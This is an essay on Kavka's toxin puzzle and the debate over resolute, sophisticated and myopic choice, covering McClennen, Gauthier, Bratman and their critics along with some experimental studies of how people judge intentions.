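# Resolute choice and the toxin puzzle

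## Kavka's puzzle and three ways of choosing over time

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of action and the theory of rational choice. Gregory Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagined a person who can earn a fortune tonight by intending to do something unpleasant tomorrow, although by tomorrow she will gain nothing from doing it. An intention here is a settled commitment to act later, which normally controls what a person does when the time comes. Philosophers of action use the puzzle to study what intentions are and how far people can choose them. Decision theorists use it to ask whether a rational person who has adopted a good plan should carry it out when another act, considered afresh, would serve her better. Edward McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, argued that sometimes she should, and called this resolute choice.

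### The offer

An eccentric billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day, but it wouldn't threaten your life or have lasting effects. He offers you a million dollars, and to earn it you only have to intend, when midnight comes, to drink the toxin the following afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether you have this intention, and you are sure that it works. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before the time for drinking. Payment depends only on the intention, so you are then free to change your mind and keep the money without drinking the toxin.

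The offer looks like easy money, and Kavka follows the thoughts of someone who has just signed. Her first idea is to form the intention, collect the million and skip the drink. But a person who expects at midnight to skip the drink does not intend to drink; as Kavka puts it, "At most you intend to intend to drink it." She then decides that she will drink, since a million is worth a day of sickness. But by the afternoon the money is either in her account or not, and drinking cannot change that. She would be a fool to drink, and since she knows this now, she again expects not to drink and so does not intend to.

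Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that she bind herself. She could promise to drink, to someone who would never release her from the promise. She could sign away all her assets to her least favourite political party in case she fails to drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she does not. Any of these would give her a reason to drink in the afternoon, and the intention would then come easily. The contract forbids them all, along with hypnosis and any scheme for forgetting the facts. Kavka also stipulates that she takes no special pride in keeping promises to herself and can find no evidence that the million goes only to people who later drink. Such evidence would have made the case resemble Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled or emptied a box according to a forecast of your choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) mentions another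 aid that Kavka does not discuss, a superstitious fear that taking the money and then not drinking would bring bad luck. Many people might rely on this fear without noticing. Without some such help, she can only grit her teeth as midnight approaches and mutter that she will drink the stuff.

The toxin story grew out of a conversation with the philosopher Tyler Burge about an earlier paper on nuclear threats, *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. In it, Kavka (1978) argued that a nation might be able to prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate if attacked. He also argued that a rational and moral agent could not form this conditional intention, because they would see conclusive reasons against retaliating. The toxin story raises the same difficulty for an unconditional intention.

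### Why the intention will not form

Kavka holds that intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting, by which he means features of the act or its consequences that the agent values. If intentions were inner performances or commands to oneself, you could form one just by performing it at midnight. Tomorrow afternoon you will have no such reason to drink the toxin, and you will have a good reason not to, because it will make you sick. You know this tonight, so you have no reasons on which to base an intention to drink, and you cannot form one. (Kavka allows at one point that you may merely find it extremely difficult.) Similarly, someone who looks out at a dry street cannot believe that it is wet, however much money she would get for believing it, because evidence constrains what people can believe. Kavka thinks reasons for action constrain what people can intend in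 much the same way.

You do have excellent reasons of another kind. A reason for intending is a benefit that comes from having the intention, and a reason for acting is a benefit that comes from doing the thing. The two usually occur together. People intend to see the dentist, for example, because seeing the dentist is good for their teeth. In this case, though, you stand to gain a million dollars by intending to drink and nothing by drinking. Philosophers call a benefit of intending autonomous when it does not depend on the act. Kavka had already offered a diagnosis in 1978. An intention that someone forms on purpose is the end of one act, forming the intention, and the beginning of another, the act intended, so one can judge it by the standards of either. When those judgments conflict, you must fail in some way. You might drink for no reason, which is irrational. You might fail to form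 an intention that would benefit you. Or you might talk yourself out of the true belief that you need not drink to get the money.

Most of the later debate about rational choice concerns the premise that you will have no reason to drink the toxin in the afternoon. McClennen and David Gauthier deny it, while Michael Bratman, a leading philosopher of planning, accepts it, as Kavka does. Other philosophers have challenged the preceding premise, which ties intentions to reasons.

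One could tighten that tie by holding that only reasons for an act can lead a person who deliberates to intend it. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, thinks this is too strict, because people do seem to form intentions for their autonomous benefits. Someone torn between two options may settle on one now to get the question off her mind and go back to work. Kavka's own principle is looser. It allows her to count such benefits, and rules out only intending an act that she believes she will have no good reason to do.

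Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, gives a counterexample to even the looser principle. Ted is cursed to drink any vial of toxin he comes across. He controls only whether he drinks it intentionally, and his intentions stay in force unless he finds a sufficient reason to revoke them. Ted can win the billionaire's money by forming the intention tonight, and tomorrow he will have no reason to revoke it, since he is going to be sick anyway. Yet he has no good reason to drink. Mele concludes that the real obstacle for the rest of us is a belief about our own conduct, because nobody can intend to do what she is convinced she will not even try to do.

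Rudy-Hiller accepts the case of Ted but asks where that conviction comes from. The answer relies on the distinction between a normative reason, which justifies an act, and a motivating reason, which explains it by citing what moved the agent. On this account, a person cannot intend an act if she believes that she will later have no motivating reason that could explain her doing it on purpose. Ordinary people foresee no motive for drinking, but Ted foresees a rather odd one, which is that he will have the intention and no reason to drop it. The proposal has the advantage of allowing for weak-willed people and people who knowingly do wrong, who form intentions that they would not try to justify.

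Rudy-Hiller's principle also bears on resolute choice. Rudy-Hiller grants that people sometimes act from sheer willfulness, doing something only because they have formed the intention to do it. Someone who knew she was like that could explain in the afternoon why she was drinking the toxin, so the principle would not prevent her from intending at midnight to drink it. The principle may well explain why most people would fail the scan, but it does not settle whether a rational person would have to.

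The question is still open. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons*, finds none of the leading explanations persuasive and thinks they fail to explain the hard part. People can intend to do things they have reasons against, and they can form an intention for the benefit of having it when nothing in particular favours the act. But they apparently cannot form an intention purely for that benefit when they have reasons against the act.

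Some evidence also suggests that non-philosophers do not share the assumption behind the puzzle. In *Toxic intentions*, Buckwalter and Turri (2024) ran three experiments based on it. Participants denied that the man in the story had a good reason to drink a toxic chemical, but still judged that he voluntarily intended to drink it. In *Impossible Intentions*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2021) tested a harder case, whether someone can intend what she believes to be impossible. In their first experiment, 540 American adults each read one of five stories, such as one about a captured soldier who declares that he will withstand torture. For half the participants, the character believed the act was possible; for the other half, the character believed it was impossible. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the character intended the act averaged 6.32 in the "possible" versions and 5.25 in the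 "impossible" ones, still well above the midpoint of 4.

In the second experiment, 290 participants read about Sabrina, a physicist who says that she will solve a certain proof. In one version of the story, she believes the proof is impossible. Of the participants who read that version, 94% chose "does intend" over "does not intend". But when the options were that she "actually does intend" to solve it or "is only telling herself she intends" to, only 46% chose the first, which is no better than chance. A third experiment, with 140 participants, kept the second pair of options but added a sentence to the story in which Sabrina drops all her other work for the proof. The share who said she actually intended to solve it rose to 82%.

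These results concern how people apply the word "intend", so they are weak evidence about whether anyone could pass the scan. Sabrina's case also differs from the toxin drinker's because a large prize gives her a reason to solve the proof, while the toxin drinker has no reason to drink. The middle result seems to me the most relevant to Kavka's puzzle.

The scanner is meant to distinguish people who intend to drink the toxin from people who only tell themselves they do. When participants were given this same contrast, they no longer took Sabrina at her word until they saw her change her conduct.

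### The tree and the three choosers

Decision theorists start from the order of the choices and the value of each outcome. Here the million is worth +100 and the day of illness −10, though other figures would work as long as the million outweighs the illness.

A choice node is a point in a sequence of decisions where the agent chooses. At the midnight node, she forms the intention to drink or does not. Each choice leads to its own afternoon node, where she drinks or does not. If she formed the intention, she ends with 100 − 10 = 90 if she drinks and 100 if she does not. If she did not form it, she ends with −10 if she drinks and 0 if she does not. Not drinking is therefore better by 10 at either afternoon node.

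She cannot plan at midnight to take the path worth 100, though she might end up on it by changing her mind later. A plan specifies what to do at each choice node the agent may reach, so a plan to intend to drink and then not drink is really a plan not to drink, which is what the scanner would detect. That leaves two serious candidates, the plan worth 0 and the plan worth 90. She prefers 90 to 0 both at midnight and in the afternoon, unlike someone who gives in to temptation, whose preferences shift as the temptation gets close.

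McClennen traces the contrast between the first two ways of choosing to an article by the economist Robert Strotz, much of which deals with people who overvalue consumption in the near future. Myopic choice means choosing at each node without asking whether one will carry out the rest of the plan. At midnight the myopic chooser compares 0 with 90 and decides to drink. In the afternoon she compares 90 with 100 and doesn't drink. If her midnight intention was genuine, she gets 100, so this is an unusual case in which shortsightedness would help. Strotz's shortsighted consumers keep abandoning their savings plans. But she can form the intention only by overlooking the obvious fact that she won't drink. Kavka's agent understands her situation perfectly well, so she can't form the intention however hard she tries, and she gets 0.

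The sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer at later nodes and adopts only plans that she will then want to carry out. Reasoning backwards, she sees that in the afternoon she will prefer 100 to 90 and so will not drink. She therefore rejects the plan to intend and drink, which leaves the plan worth 0. She would gladly precommit, which means arranging in advance, usually at a cost, to be forced or given an incentive to carry out a plan. If she could give up 5 to set up a penalty of more than 10 for not drinking, she would drink and end with 85. People often precommit outside the puzzle; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker who signs up for automatic retirement deposits because she knows she would otherwise spend the money. Kavka's contract rules out such arrangements, so the sophisticated chooser stays at 0.

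Resolute choice means adopting the plan that is best as a whole and carrying it out because one adopted it, even when a fresh choice would go the other way. The resolute chooser picks the plan worth 90 over the one worth 0. The scanner detects her intention, she receives the money, and in the afternoon she drinks the toxin. She ends up with 10 less than if she had refused to drink at the last moment, 90 more than the sophisticated chooser, and 5 more than the chooser who paid for a penalty. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* describes the earlier self of McClennen's resolute agent as a controlling self, from which the later self is not completely independent. McClennen argues the point with a modified version of Kavka's story.

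Separability is the requirement to choose at each node as if the decision problem began there. A stranger who first faced the problem in the afternoon, with a million dollars already in her account and the vial on the table, would not drink. Separability requires the same choice from someone who also went through the midnight stage. The myopic and sophisticated choosers both satisfy it and differ only in foresight, because the sophisticated chooser knows at midnight how she will choose in the afternoon, while the myopic chooser has not considered this. The resolute chooser violates separability because she drinks on account of what she decided the night before, even though her options and their consequences are the same as the stranger's.

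Separability is appealing because consequences lie in the future, and at the afternoon node the only consequence of drinking is a day of sickness. For an agent who accepts separability, a decision made at midnight has no force in the afternoon unless she would make it again, so only a future penalty or reward can hold her to it. But she ends with 0, while the resolute chooser ends with 90, and she would never deny that 90 is better.

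## The case for drinking: McClennen and Gauthier

McClennen treats the gap between 0 and 90 as an argument against separability. He thinks an agent has a reason to change how she chooses if her way of choosing leaves her worse off by her own standards and she could choose in some other way. David Gauthier, best known for trying to derive morality from rational self-interest, reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he asks how a person should deliberate if she wants her life to go as well as possible. Both philosophers think that a rational person can win the million and will then drink the toxin.

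### A stricter test

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen modifies Kavka's story so that the machine checks at midnight for an intention to drink and for the capacity to act on it. Bratman (1992) explains in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that a person has this capacity, in McClennen's sense, only if she will not later reconsider the intention and abandon it.

In Kavka's version, the myopic chooser could end with 100, and so could someone who managed to forget the facts for an evening. With McClennen's machine, neither gets the money, because neither will drink. If the machine is accurate, only people who will drink the toxin get the million dollars, so nobody can end with 100 and the choice is between 90 and 0.

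McClennen's machine thus supplies a kind of evidence that Kavka had ruled out, and Bratman notes that the story now resembles Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In that version, you can see both the million and the smaller sum that the predictor expected you to leave behind before you choose. Taking the smaller sum as well would cost you nothing. The toxin drinker is in the same position in the afternoon, so the stricter test gives her no new benefit from drinking. It does make the comparison clearer, because it rules out the lucky person who intended to drink, changed her mind and got 100.

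### Tonight's self and tomorrow's

McClennen sees the puzzle as a coordination problem between the agent tonight and the agent tomorrow. Tonight it is in her interest to plan to drink and to be capable of carrying out the plan, but tomorrow it will not be in her interest to drink. In a passage that Bratman quotes, McClennen argues that she can gain by coordinating "the decisions of different time slices of oneself". She does so by adopting a policy of not reconsidering such a plan unless she learns something new. If she has really adopted the policy, the machine detects the capacity, she gets the money, and she drinks.

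This argument borrows from Bratman's own theory. Bratman holds that people need settled intentions because deliberation takes time, and because they have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. A habit of leaving settled questions alone can therefore be justified by its long-term results. Friends will be more willing to arrange lunch with you if they know you rarely back out. Someone writing a book can justify the sacrifices of the first year if she knows she tends to finish things. McClennen thinks a habit that wins you a million dollars is reasonable on the same grounds, though Bratman rejects this extension of his view.

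In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) develops the comparison between selves using an idea from the economist Menahem Yaari, who treated a person's selves at different times as separate players in a game. Players who each do what is best for themselves can end up with a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. The sophisticated chooser ends with 0 in this way, although her midnight and afternoon selves would both prefer 90.

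McClennen's condition for sticking to a plan is that the earlier self who makes it and the later self who carries it out can both reasonably expect to benefit from the policy of sticking to plans. The toxin drinker meets this condition. The condition also prevents an earlier self from using resolute choice to tyrannize a later one.

The obstacle is separability, and McClennen finds the arguments for it weak. Some of its defenders say that a choice must come from the preferences a person has when she makes it, because a past decision cannot act directly on a later choice. He replies that she may now have a reason to do what she decided earlier. Other defenders appeal to intuition, but after forty years of debate many theorists report the opposite intuition. The remaining way to judge separability is by its practical results, which count against it in cases like this one.

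McClennen adds that decision theorists already accept this kind of argument. They reject myopic choice because sophisticated choosers do better, and they assume that anyone who understands this can learn to look ahead. Resolute choosers do better still, so anyone who understands that has a reason to become resolute. The parallel is good but inexact. Looking ahead corrects the myopic chooser's mistake about what she will do, but the sophisticated chooser has made no factual mistake, so McClennen has to persuade her to change her standards for choosing. He also grants that someone who doubts her own capacity for rational choice has less reason to be resolute.

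### A reason to drink

Kavka held that nobody can intend to do something they believe they will have no good reason to do. A resolute chooser can agree with this and dispute only his claim that she will have no reason to drink in the afternoon. Drinking will complete a plan that she adopted because it was the best one open to her, and she takes that as her reason. At midnight she can foresee that she will have this reason, so she can form the intention in the ordinary way, without hypnosis or sheer willpower.

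Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects this argument but states its main principle carefully: if it is rational to intend to do something in the circumstances you foresee, it is rational to do it when those circumstances arise. Usually the intention is rational because the act is, as with the visit to the dentist. Levy also notes that the plan must supply a reason to drink that outweighs a day of pain. Otherwise the agent will expect not to drink and will fail the test.

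The plan gives her a reason only once she has adopted it, and she can adopt it only if she expects to have that reason. This apparent circularity is harmless if she already accepts the general policy. She then knows before midnight that she would have a reason to carry out the plan if she adopted it, and she can adopt it on that basis.

Her reason also has to be more than a taste for keeping to plans, since Kavka's stipulations exclude that. McClennen agrees that assuming such a taste would be ad hoc. In his account, the agent gives weight to her past decision because she wants to further her own projects and has seen what she would lose by choosing afresh each time. She behaves as if she valued carrying out plans for its own sake, but she does so because of what she gains. Mele (1996) criticises both McClennen and Gauthier in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* for how they connect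 a rational intention to a rational act.

### The price of tying your hands

Much of the case for resolute choice depends on comparing it with binding devices, which Kavka's contract forbids. Even if the billionaire allowed a device that cost 5, the sophisticated chooser would end with 85, compared with the resolute chooser's 90. In McClennen's example, a person pays someone else to carry out her irrevocable instructions. A resolute person can save the fee by carrying out the plan herself.

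The earlier and later selves may disagree about other things, but both would rather keep to a plan voluntarily than be forced to. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* gives the example of Irene, who wants to diet, expects to give up, and considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut. The earlier Irene values sticking to the diet at 5, the wired jaw at 4 and giving up at 1. The later Irene values giving up at 5, sticking to the diet at 3 and the wired jaw at 1, so both prefer the diet to the wire. Piper suggests that the later Irene may keep to her diet out of gratitude and relief at having escaped the dentist. The toxin drinker might feel a similar relief, but by the afternoon nobody can impose the device on her, so relief will move her only if she gives weight to an alternative that is no longer available.

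Binding devices also reduce a person's freedom and cannot adapt to surprises. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he would not steer towards the Sirens, and he would have been helpless if they had mutinied. McClennen requires a resolute agent to keep to her plan only if events unfold as she expected. If she learned in the morning that the toxin was lethal, she could refuse to drink it, while a device that forced her to drink, even a free one, might kill her.

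McClennen extended his defence from plans to rules in *Pragmatic Rationality and Rules* (1997). As Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* describes his view, a plan should govern later choices when the agent can defend it both when she plans and when she chooses. Coordination over time saves scarce resources, which she values at both times. The 1993 article uses a distinction from John Rawls to explain what it means for a rule to govern a choice. A maxim sums up past experience, and people may set it aside whenever a case calls for it, but people who take part in a practice give up the right to decide each case on its merits. The resolute chooser treats her plan like the rules of a practice. She can debate its merits before midnight, but the next afternoon she does not ask whether skipping the drink would be better.

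McClennen concludes that weakness of will is a sign of imperfect rationality, and that advice about precommitment is meant for people who are not fully rational. The toxin puzzle fits this conclusion poorly, because someone who skips the drink has not given in to temptation in the usual sense.

Gauthier makes the comparison with precommitment more vivid. In his version of the puzzle, the donor pays at midnight and you are to drink the toxin at eight the next morning. He imagines that just before midnight someone straps you to a couch and runs a tube from the vial to your mouth, with a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. You would have a miserable night and then a day of illness. A million dollars would be well worth it if the donor accepted the straps as evidence of your intention and you had no less unpleasant device. But it would be better still to make up your mind to drink and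 avoid the miserable night.

An opponent can accept all of this and still say that drinking is irrational. On her view, it is rational to make up your mind to drink, if you can, but this is hard because drinking itself remains irrational. The couch example shows that the million is worth the illness, which nobody denied. Gauthier needs his theory of deliberation to show that a person who is free to walk away in the morning has a reason to drink.

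### The two harvests

On the usual view, a person who wants her life to go as well as possible should always do whatever will make it go best from that moment on. Gauthier challenges this view with a story adapted from David Hume. Your crops ripen next week, and your neighbour's ripen the week after. You would both do better harvesting together than alone, and she will help you if she expects you to help her in return. But once your crops are in, helping her will only make you worse off. You are about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so your reputation doesn't matter, and you have no feelings about her.

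Your neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and you are a poor liar, so you need to give her a sincere assurance to get her help. You cannot do this if you know that you will have sufficient reason not to help her when the time comes. She can work this out too, so you harvest alone and both of you lose. The neighbour corresponds to the brain scanner, and her help to the million dollars. The example strengthens Gauthier's case because it is ordinary, so someone who dismisses the toxin puzzle as too strange to matter still has to decide what to say about the harvest.

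One response is that a rational person should make herself irrational for the occasion by talking herself into the false belief that returning the help is rational, and then give her assurance. Gauthier thinks this response relies on a mistaken parallel between acting and believing. Whether a belief is true does not depend on how anyone reasons, so it can benefit someone to hold a belief that the evidence doesn't support. The response assumes that acts also have a standard independent of reasoning, which is to make one's life go best from then on, and that deliberation is just a more or less reliable way of meeting it.

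Gauthier doesn't think acts need such a standard. A person deliberates to serve her aim, so she should judge a procedure of deliberation by its whole effect on how her life goes. That includes the effect of the actions it recommends and of those it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. A procedure that lets her give her word and then requires her to keep it will serve her better than one that leaves her to harvest alone, so it is the rational procedure. An act is rational if a rational procedure supports it, even when a different act would be better from then on.

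Levy agrees that this is the best procedure to have but denies that every act it recommends is rational. Gauthier admits that this position isn't formally contradictory, but he objects that it makes rational deliberation self-defeating when an available alternative does not. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

### Commitments that turn out badly

Gauthier does not think people should keep every commitment. Suppose you promise to meet someone tomorrow no matter what, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would cause only a minor inconvenience, you should break the promise. But you should not drop a commitment merely because you could have made a better one. If you offer $100 for something whose owner would have taken $50, you should still pay the $100. People would be foolish to deal with you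 if they knew you would go back on any offer you later thought too high.

Under Gauthier's test, when the time comes to act, you compare how your life will go if you keep the commitment with how it would have gone if you had never made one. If keeping it leaves you at least as well off, you keep it. An object worth $100 to you, for example, is still worth having at that price. If keeping it leaves you worse off, as with the promise about the meeting, the commitment has proved foolish, and you do whatever is best from then on.

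The toxin drinker passes this test because she gets 90 by drinking and would have got 0 if she had not intended to drink. The 100 is not part of the comparison, because no plan open to her would have produced it. The farmer whose neighbour has already helped him should return the help for the same reason.

A failed threat gives the opposite result. Suppose you and your neighbour share the upkeep of a lane that runs from the public road past your farm to hers. She decides to stop contributing because she knows you need your part of the lane and will maintain it anyway. You threaten to let it fall into disrepair. If she ignores you and you carry out the threat, you both lose the lane. Without the threat, you would have maintained it alone, which you prefer to losing it. Carrying out the threat would therefore not be rational, and since you can see this in advance, you cannot sincerely make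 it.

A person has to honour an assurance after it has worked, but has to carry out a threat only after it has failed. Kavka thought the toxin and nuclear deterrence raised the same difficulty. On Gauthier's account they differ, because a rational person would drink the toxin but would not carry out a retaliation that brought disaster on herself. Gauthier had defended the rationality of deterrence in earlier papers, and he accepts that his new argument undercuts that defence.

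Gauthier allows for some threats as part of a wider policy. A firm might plan to retaliate whenever a competitor cuts prices. The firm may lose money by retaliating on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy, in which case its managers can rationally retaliate. But no policy can justify what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, because the firm or person carrying it out would lose more than the whole policy could gain.

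His limit also rules out some worthwhile bargains. Suppose there is a 20% chance that returning your neighbour's help will turn out badly for you. In Gauthier's figures, you get 8 if you help each other and your luck is good, 0 if you help each other and your luck is bad, and 5 if neither of you helps. An unconditional assurance is therefore worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to you in advance. But if your luck were bad, keeping your word would leave you with 0 instead of 5, so you would not keep it. You can sincerely offer only to help if your luck is good. That offer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to your neighbour, who gets 9 by harvesting alone, so she turns it down. A policy of giving unconditional assurances might solve the problem, because the good occasions could make up for the bad ones. Kavka's puzzle involves no such gamble, which makes it one of the easier cases for Gauthier.

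### Where Gauthier and McClennen differ

Gauthier returned to the subject in *Rethinking the Toxin Puzzle* (1998), which Levy lists among the defenses of drinking. Levy reconstructs an argument from several of Gauthier's papers that focuses on whole courses of action rather than procedures of deliberation. The agent can intend to drink and then drink, or she can do neither. Intending to drink and later changing her mind does not count as a course of action, because she cannot plan it. Drinking is rational because it belongs to the better course. She should abandon that course only if she comes to expect that finishing it will leave her worse off than if she had never begun, which is the same limit as in 1994.

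McClennen describes his argument as parallel to Gauthier's and regards the differences as minor for his purposes. One difference is what the agent prefers when the vial is in front of her. Gauthier called someone who cooperates when she could gain more by defecting a "constrained maximizer". McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, finds the name misleading because his rational agent never acts against her preferences among the acts open to her at the time. In the afternoon she prefers to drink, although she would prefer not to if she considered the outcomes apart from her plan. Gauthier's agent recognises that her life would go better from then on if she didn't drink, but she drinks because she has limited herself to acts that fit her commitment.

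The two also set different limits. Gauthier asks whether the agent is at least as well off as she would have been with no commitment, and McClennen asks whether both selves can expect to benefit from the policy. By both tests, the toxin drinker should drink. Gauthier and McClennen probably agree about the lane as well, since the person who has to let it decay has gained nothing from the threat. The risky harvest is harder to settle by McClennen's test, because the farmer foresaw the bad luck when he gave his word.

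McClennen is also more optimistic than Gauthier. He believes that a fully rational person will not miss the gains from coordinating with her later self. Gauthier concludes, with some regret, that no account of reasons can guarantee this. For example, someone might escape a serious misfortune by sincerely making an apocalyptic threat, but a rational person cannot do so because she knows she would not carry it out.

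## The case against drinking, and the replies

Critics of McClennen and Gauthier can accept that the plan to drink is worth 90 and that the sophisticated chooser ends up with 0. They deny that this gives anyone a reason to drink once the money is in the bank.

### What is still open in the afternoon

By the afternoon, the agent can no longer choose between the plan worth 90 and the plan worth 0. The sophisticated chooser therefore concludes that the plan's success is no reason to take its last step, which is drinking the toxin.

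Rabinowicz defends a view of this kind in *Money Pump with Foresight*, while admitting how large the resulting losses can be. Someone with cyclical preferences prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. A trader offers her y for x, then z for y, then x for z, and charges a small fee each time. If she accepts every offer, she ends up with what she started with, minus three fees. Many philosophers thought that a sophisticated chooser would foresee the loss and refuse to start. Rabinowicz found a version in which a sophisticated chooser loses money too, because the trader keeps making offers even if she turned down the earlier ones. A resolute chooser who finds some outcome in the cycle acceptable can escape by picking that outcome at the start and trading only until she reaches it.

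McClennen would count this in favour of resoluteness, but Rabinowicz denies that such losses prove anyone irrational, because a decision's rationality depends on the agent's beliefs and values when she makes it. If she can control her later choices by making a commitment, she should take that into account. If she can't, she lacks a useful ability but need not be making a mistake. People have this ability in different degrees and can improve it with training.

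Rabinowicz compares one person at different times to a married couple who own everything jointly and trade without consulting each other. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. They start with x. The wife pays a trader a fee to swap x for y, her husband pays to swap y for z, and the wife pays to swap z for x. They end up with x again, having lost three fees, although neither has cyclical preferences and each liked every trade they made. The couple would do better to coordinate, but each of them acted rationally. Rabinowicz thinks much the same is true of the person at different times.

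The comparison fits the toxin drinker rather badly, because the husband and wife want different things, while her midnight and afternoon selves both prefer 90 to 0. McClennen's coordination argument relies on that agreement. A critic can still answer that 0 is no longer a possible outcome by the afternoon, so the agreement doesn't settle whether she should drink.

Rabinowicz's own proposal, called wise choice, is a compromise. A wise chooser treats a plan as feasible only if she expects to carry it out once she has adopted it, and she picks the best feasible plan. Someone who knows she keeps her resolutions therefore has more plans to choose from than someone who knows she doesn't. This seems to make the plan worth 90 feasible for some people and not others. Whether it would be rational for those people to drink still depends, by Rabinowicz's standard, on what they value in the afternoon.

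### Can success justify a way of choosing?

McClennen and Gauthier both assume that we can justify a way of choosing as rational by showing that it gets people what they want. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, argues that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify it. Suppose someone who cares only about money, and doesn't mind risk, turns down a sure dollar for a 10% chance of $100. She hasn't chosen badly, even though she will probably get nothing.

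That example depends on luck, which plays no part in the toxin puzzle. A more relevant argument comes from David Velleman, whom Verbeek discusses. Velleman thinks that the question of which way of choosing is rational is a question about what is true. If we treat it as a practical choice, we need a standard of rational choice to make it, and the parties disagree about that standard. A pragmatist can reply that she recommends resoluteness because adopting it is beneficial, and that she needs no further justification. Verbeek thinks the charge of circularity is convincing only to people who already share Velleman's view of the question.

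But the toxin puzzle makes the pragmatist's reply look odd. Resoluteness wins the million partly because the scanner rewards the agent for being resolute, not only because it leads the agent to good plans. Verbeek's critic of pragmatism sees little difference between defending resoluteness on these grounds and saying that you should believe resoluteness is rational because the belief pays. Similarly, paying Kavka's observer of the dry street to believe it was wet would not provide evidence of rain.

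Gauthier rejects this parallel between acting and believing. A Russian under Stalin might realise that she would be better off believing everything the Communist Party claimed, while seeing that the evidence was against it. But Gauthier thinks nobody could recognise that an act would make her life go better and still think it irrational. Verbeek replies that Gauthier has compared the wrong things. Beliefs aim at truth in the way that acts aim at success, and nobody can recognise that a belief is true and still think she has no grounds for it, so the parallel holds. A rational procedure can sometimes lead to a false belief, just as it can sometimes lead to an unsuccessful act.

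Success still matters on Verbeek's account, because a rational planner must be justified in believing that her way of choosing will succeed. This requirement is awkward for the sophisticated chooser, who knows before midnight that she will end with 0. Her only defense is that she would not have carried out any better plan.

Verbeek also argues that different cases call for different ways of choosing. A person tempted by a highly addictive drug should be sophisticated and never try it, because she can't trust herself to stop. Mark, a boy who finds girls repulsive, foresees that in a year or so he will want their company. He could enrol in an all-male military school or resolve to keep away from girls, but he would do better to choose myopically, doing nothing and letting his tastes change.

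These cases would refute the claim that people should always be resolute, but McClennen asks for resoluteness only where the earlier and later selves can both expect to benefit. Mark's later self would gain nothing from avoiding girls. The toxin drinker's preferences don't change as Mark's do, so the examples do little to weaken the case for drinking.

### Rule-worship

Bratman accepts more of McClennen's argument. His own defence of stable intentions is a two-tier theory, in which he judges habits or policies by their results and single acts by how well they fit those habits or policies.

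Such theories face an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against rule utilitarianism. Suppose a rule of keeping promises has the best results overall, but you would do more good by breaking a promise you made to a dying person on a desert island. Smart called keeping the promise anyway "superstitious rule-worship". You accepted the rule because of its results, so you have no good reason to ignore the results now. The objection applies to what Bratman calls reflective agents, who look for a justification for both their rules and their individual acts.

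In his 1992 article, Bratman responds by limiting the cases in which a habit can justify keeping to a plan. Suppose you arrive at the theatre, find that tickets cost more than you expected, and go in anyway. If you had stopped to think, you might have gone to a concert instead. But thinking takes time, and changing one plan can upset others. If your habit of ignoring such surprises serves you well in the long run, you were reasonable to go in, even if this was an evening when reconsidering would have been worth the trouble. But Bratman holds that you must reconsider, despite the habit, if doing so is obviously worth the trouble and you have no special reason to distrust your judgement.

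Bratman calls this a restricted two-tier theory. Under an unrestricted theory, a reasonable person follows a habit in the whole range of cases for which it is worth having, even when it is obvious to her that she would do better this time by breaking it.

The two theories can differ because some habits worth having include no exception for obvious cases. In the toxin puzzle, the habit without the exception has better results. A person whose habit included it would not drink, so she would fail McClennen's stricter test and lose the million.

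In the afternoon, the agent would obviously do better from then on by not drinking the toxin. She has learned nothing new since midnight, which would normally be a reason not to reconsider. Bratman thinks this case is special because her reasons for forming the intention were never reasons for drinking. Under the restricted theory she should reconsider and not drink, so he concludes that McClennen needs the unrestricted theory. A reflective agent who accepted that theory would have to believe that her habits are good because of their results, while ignoring an overwhelming argument, also based on results, against drinking.

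McClennen denied defending the unrestricted theory. He described his view as a different approach, which also reduces Smart's problem, and he saw nothing in Bratman's account of planning to stop Bratman from adopting it.

Part of McClennen's theory lends some support to this reply. Rabinowicz explains that McClennen thinks adopting a plan changes which options an agent later finds worth choosing, so his toxin drinker doesn't overrule her judgement out of loyalty to a policy. This account of her state of mind is more attractive, but Smart could still ask why someone who cares about results would let a past commitment change her preference when she can see what drinking will do to her.

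### A second beer

A theory on which people should always follow their current preferences would have trouble with temptation. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (first published in 1998), Bratman (1999) looks for an account that handles both temptation and the toxin. In his example of temptation, Ann likes to read after dinner but can't concentrate if she has had more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and a good book to several beers and no book. After the first beer she prefers a second, and later in the evening she returns to her original preference. She knows all this in advance.

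If Ann is sophisticated, she can't plan to stop at one beer, because she foresees that she will want another, but if she is resolute, she makes the plan and keeps to it. Bratman thinks resolution gives the right answer for Ann but the wrong one for the toxin drinker. Alberts's *Bratman on Intending* quotes his complaint that resolution neglects "the basic fact that as agents we are temporally and causally located". A person acts at a particular moment and can affect only what comes after it.

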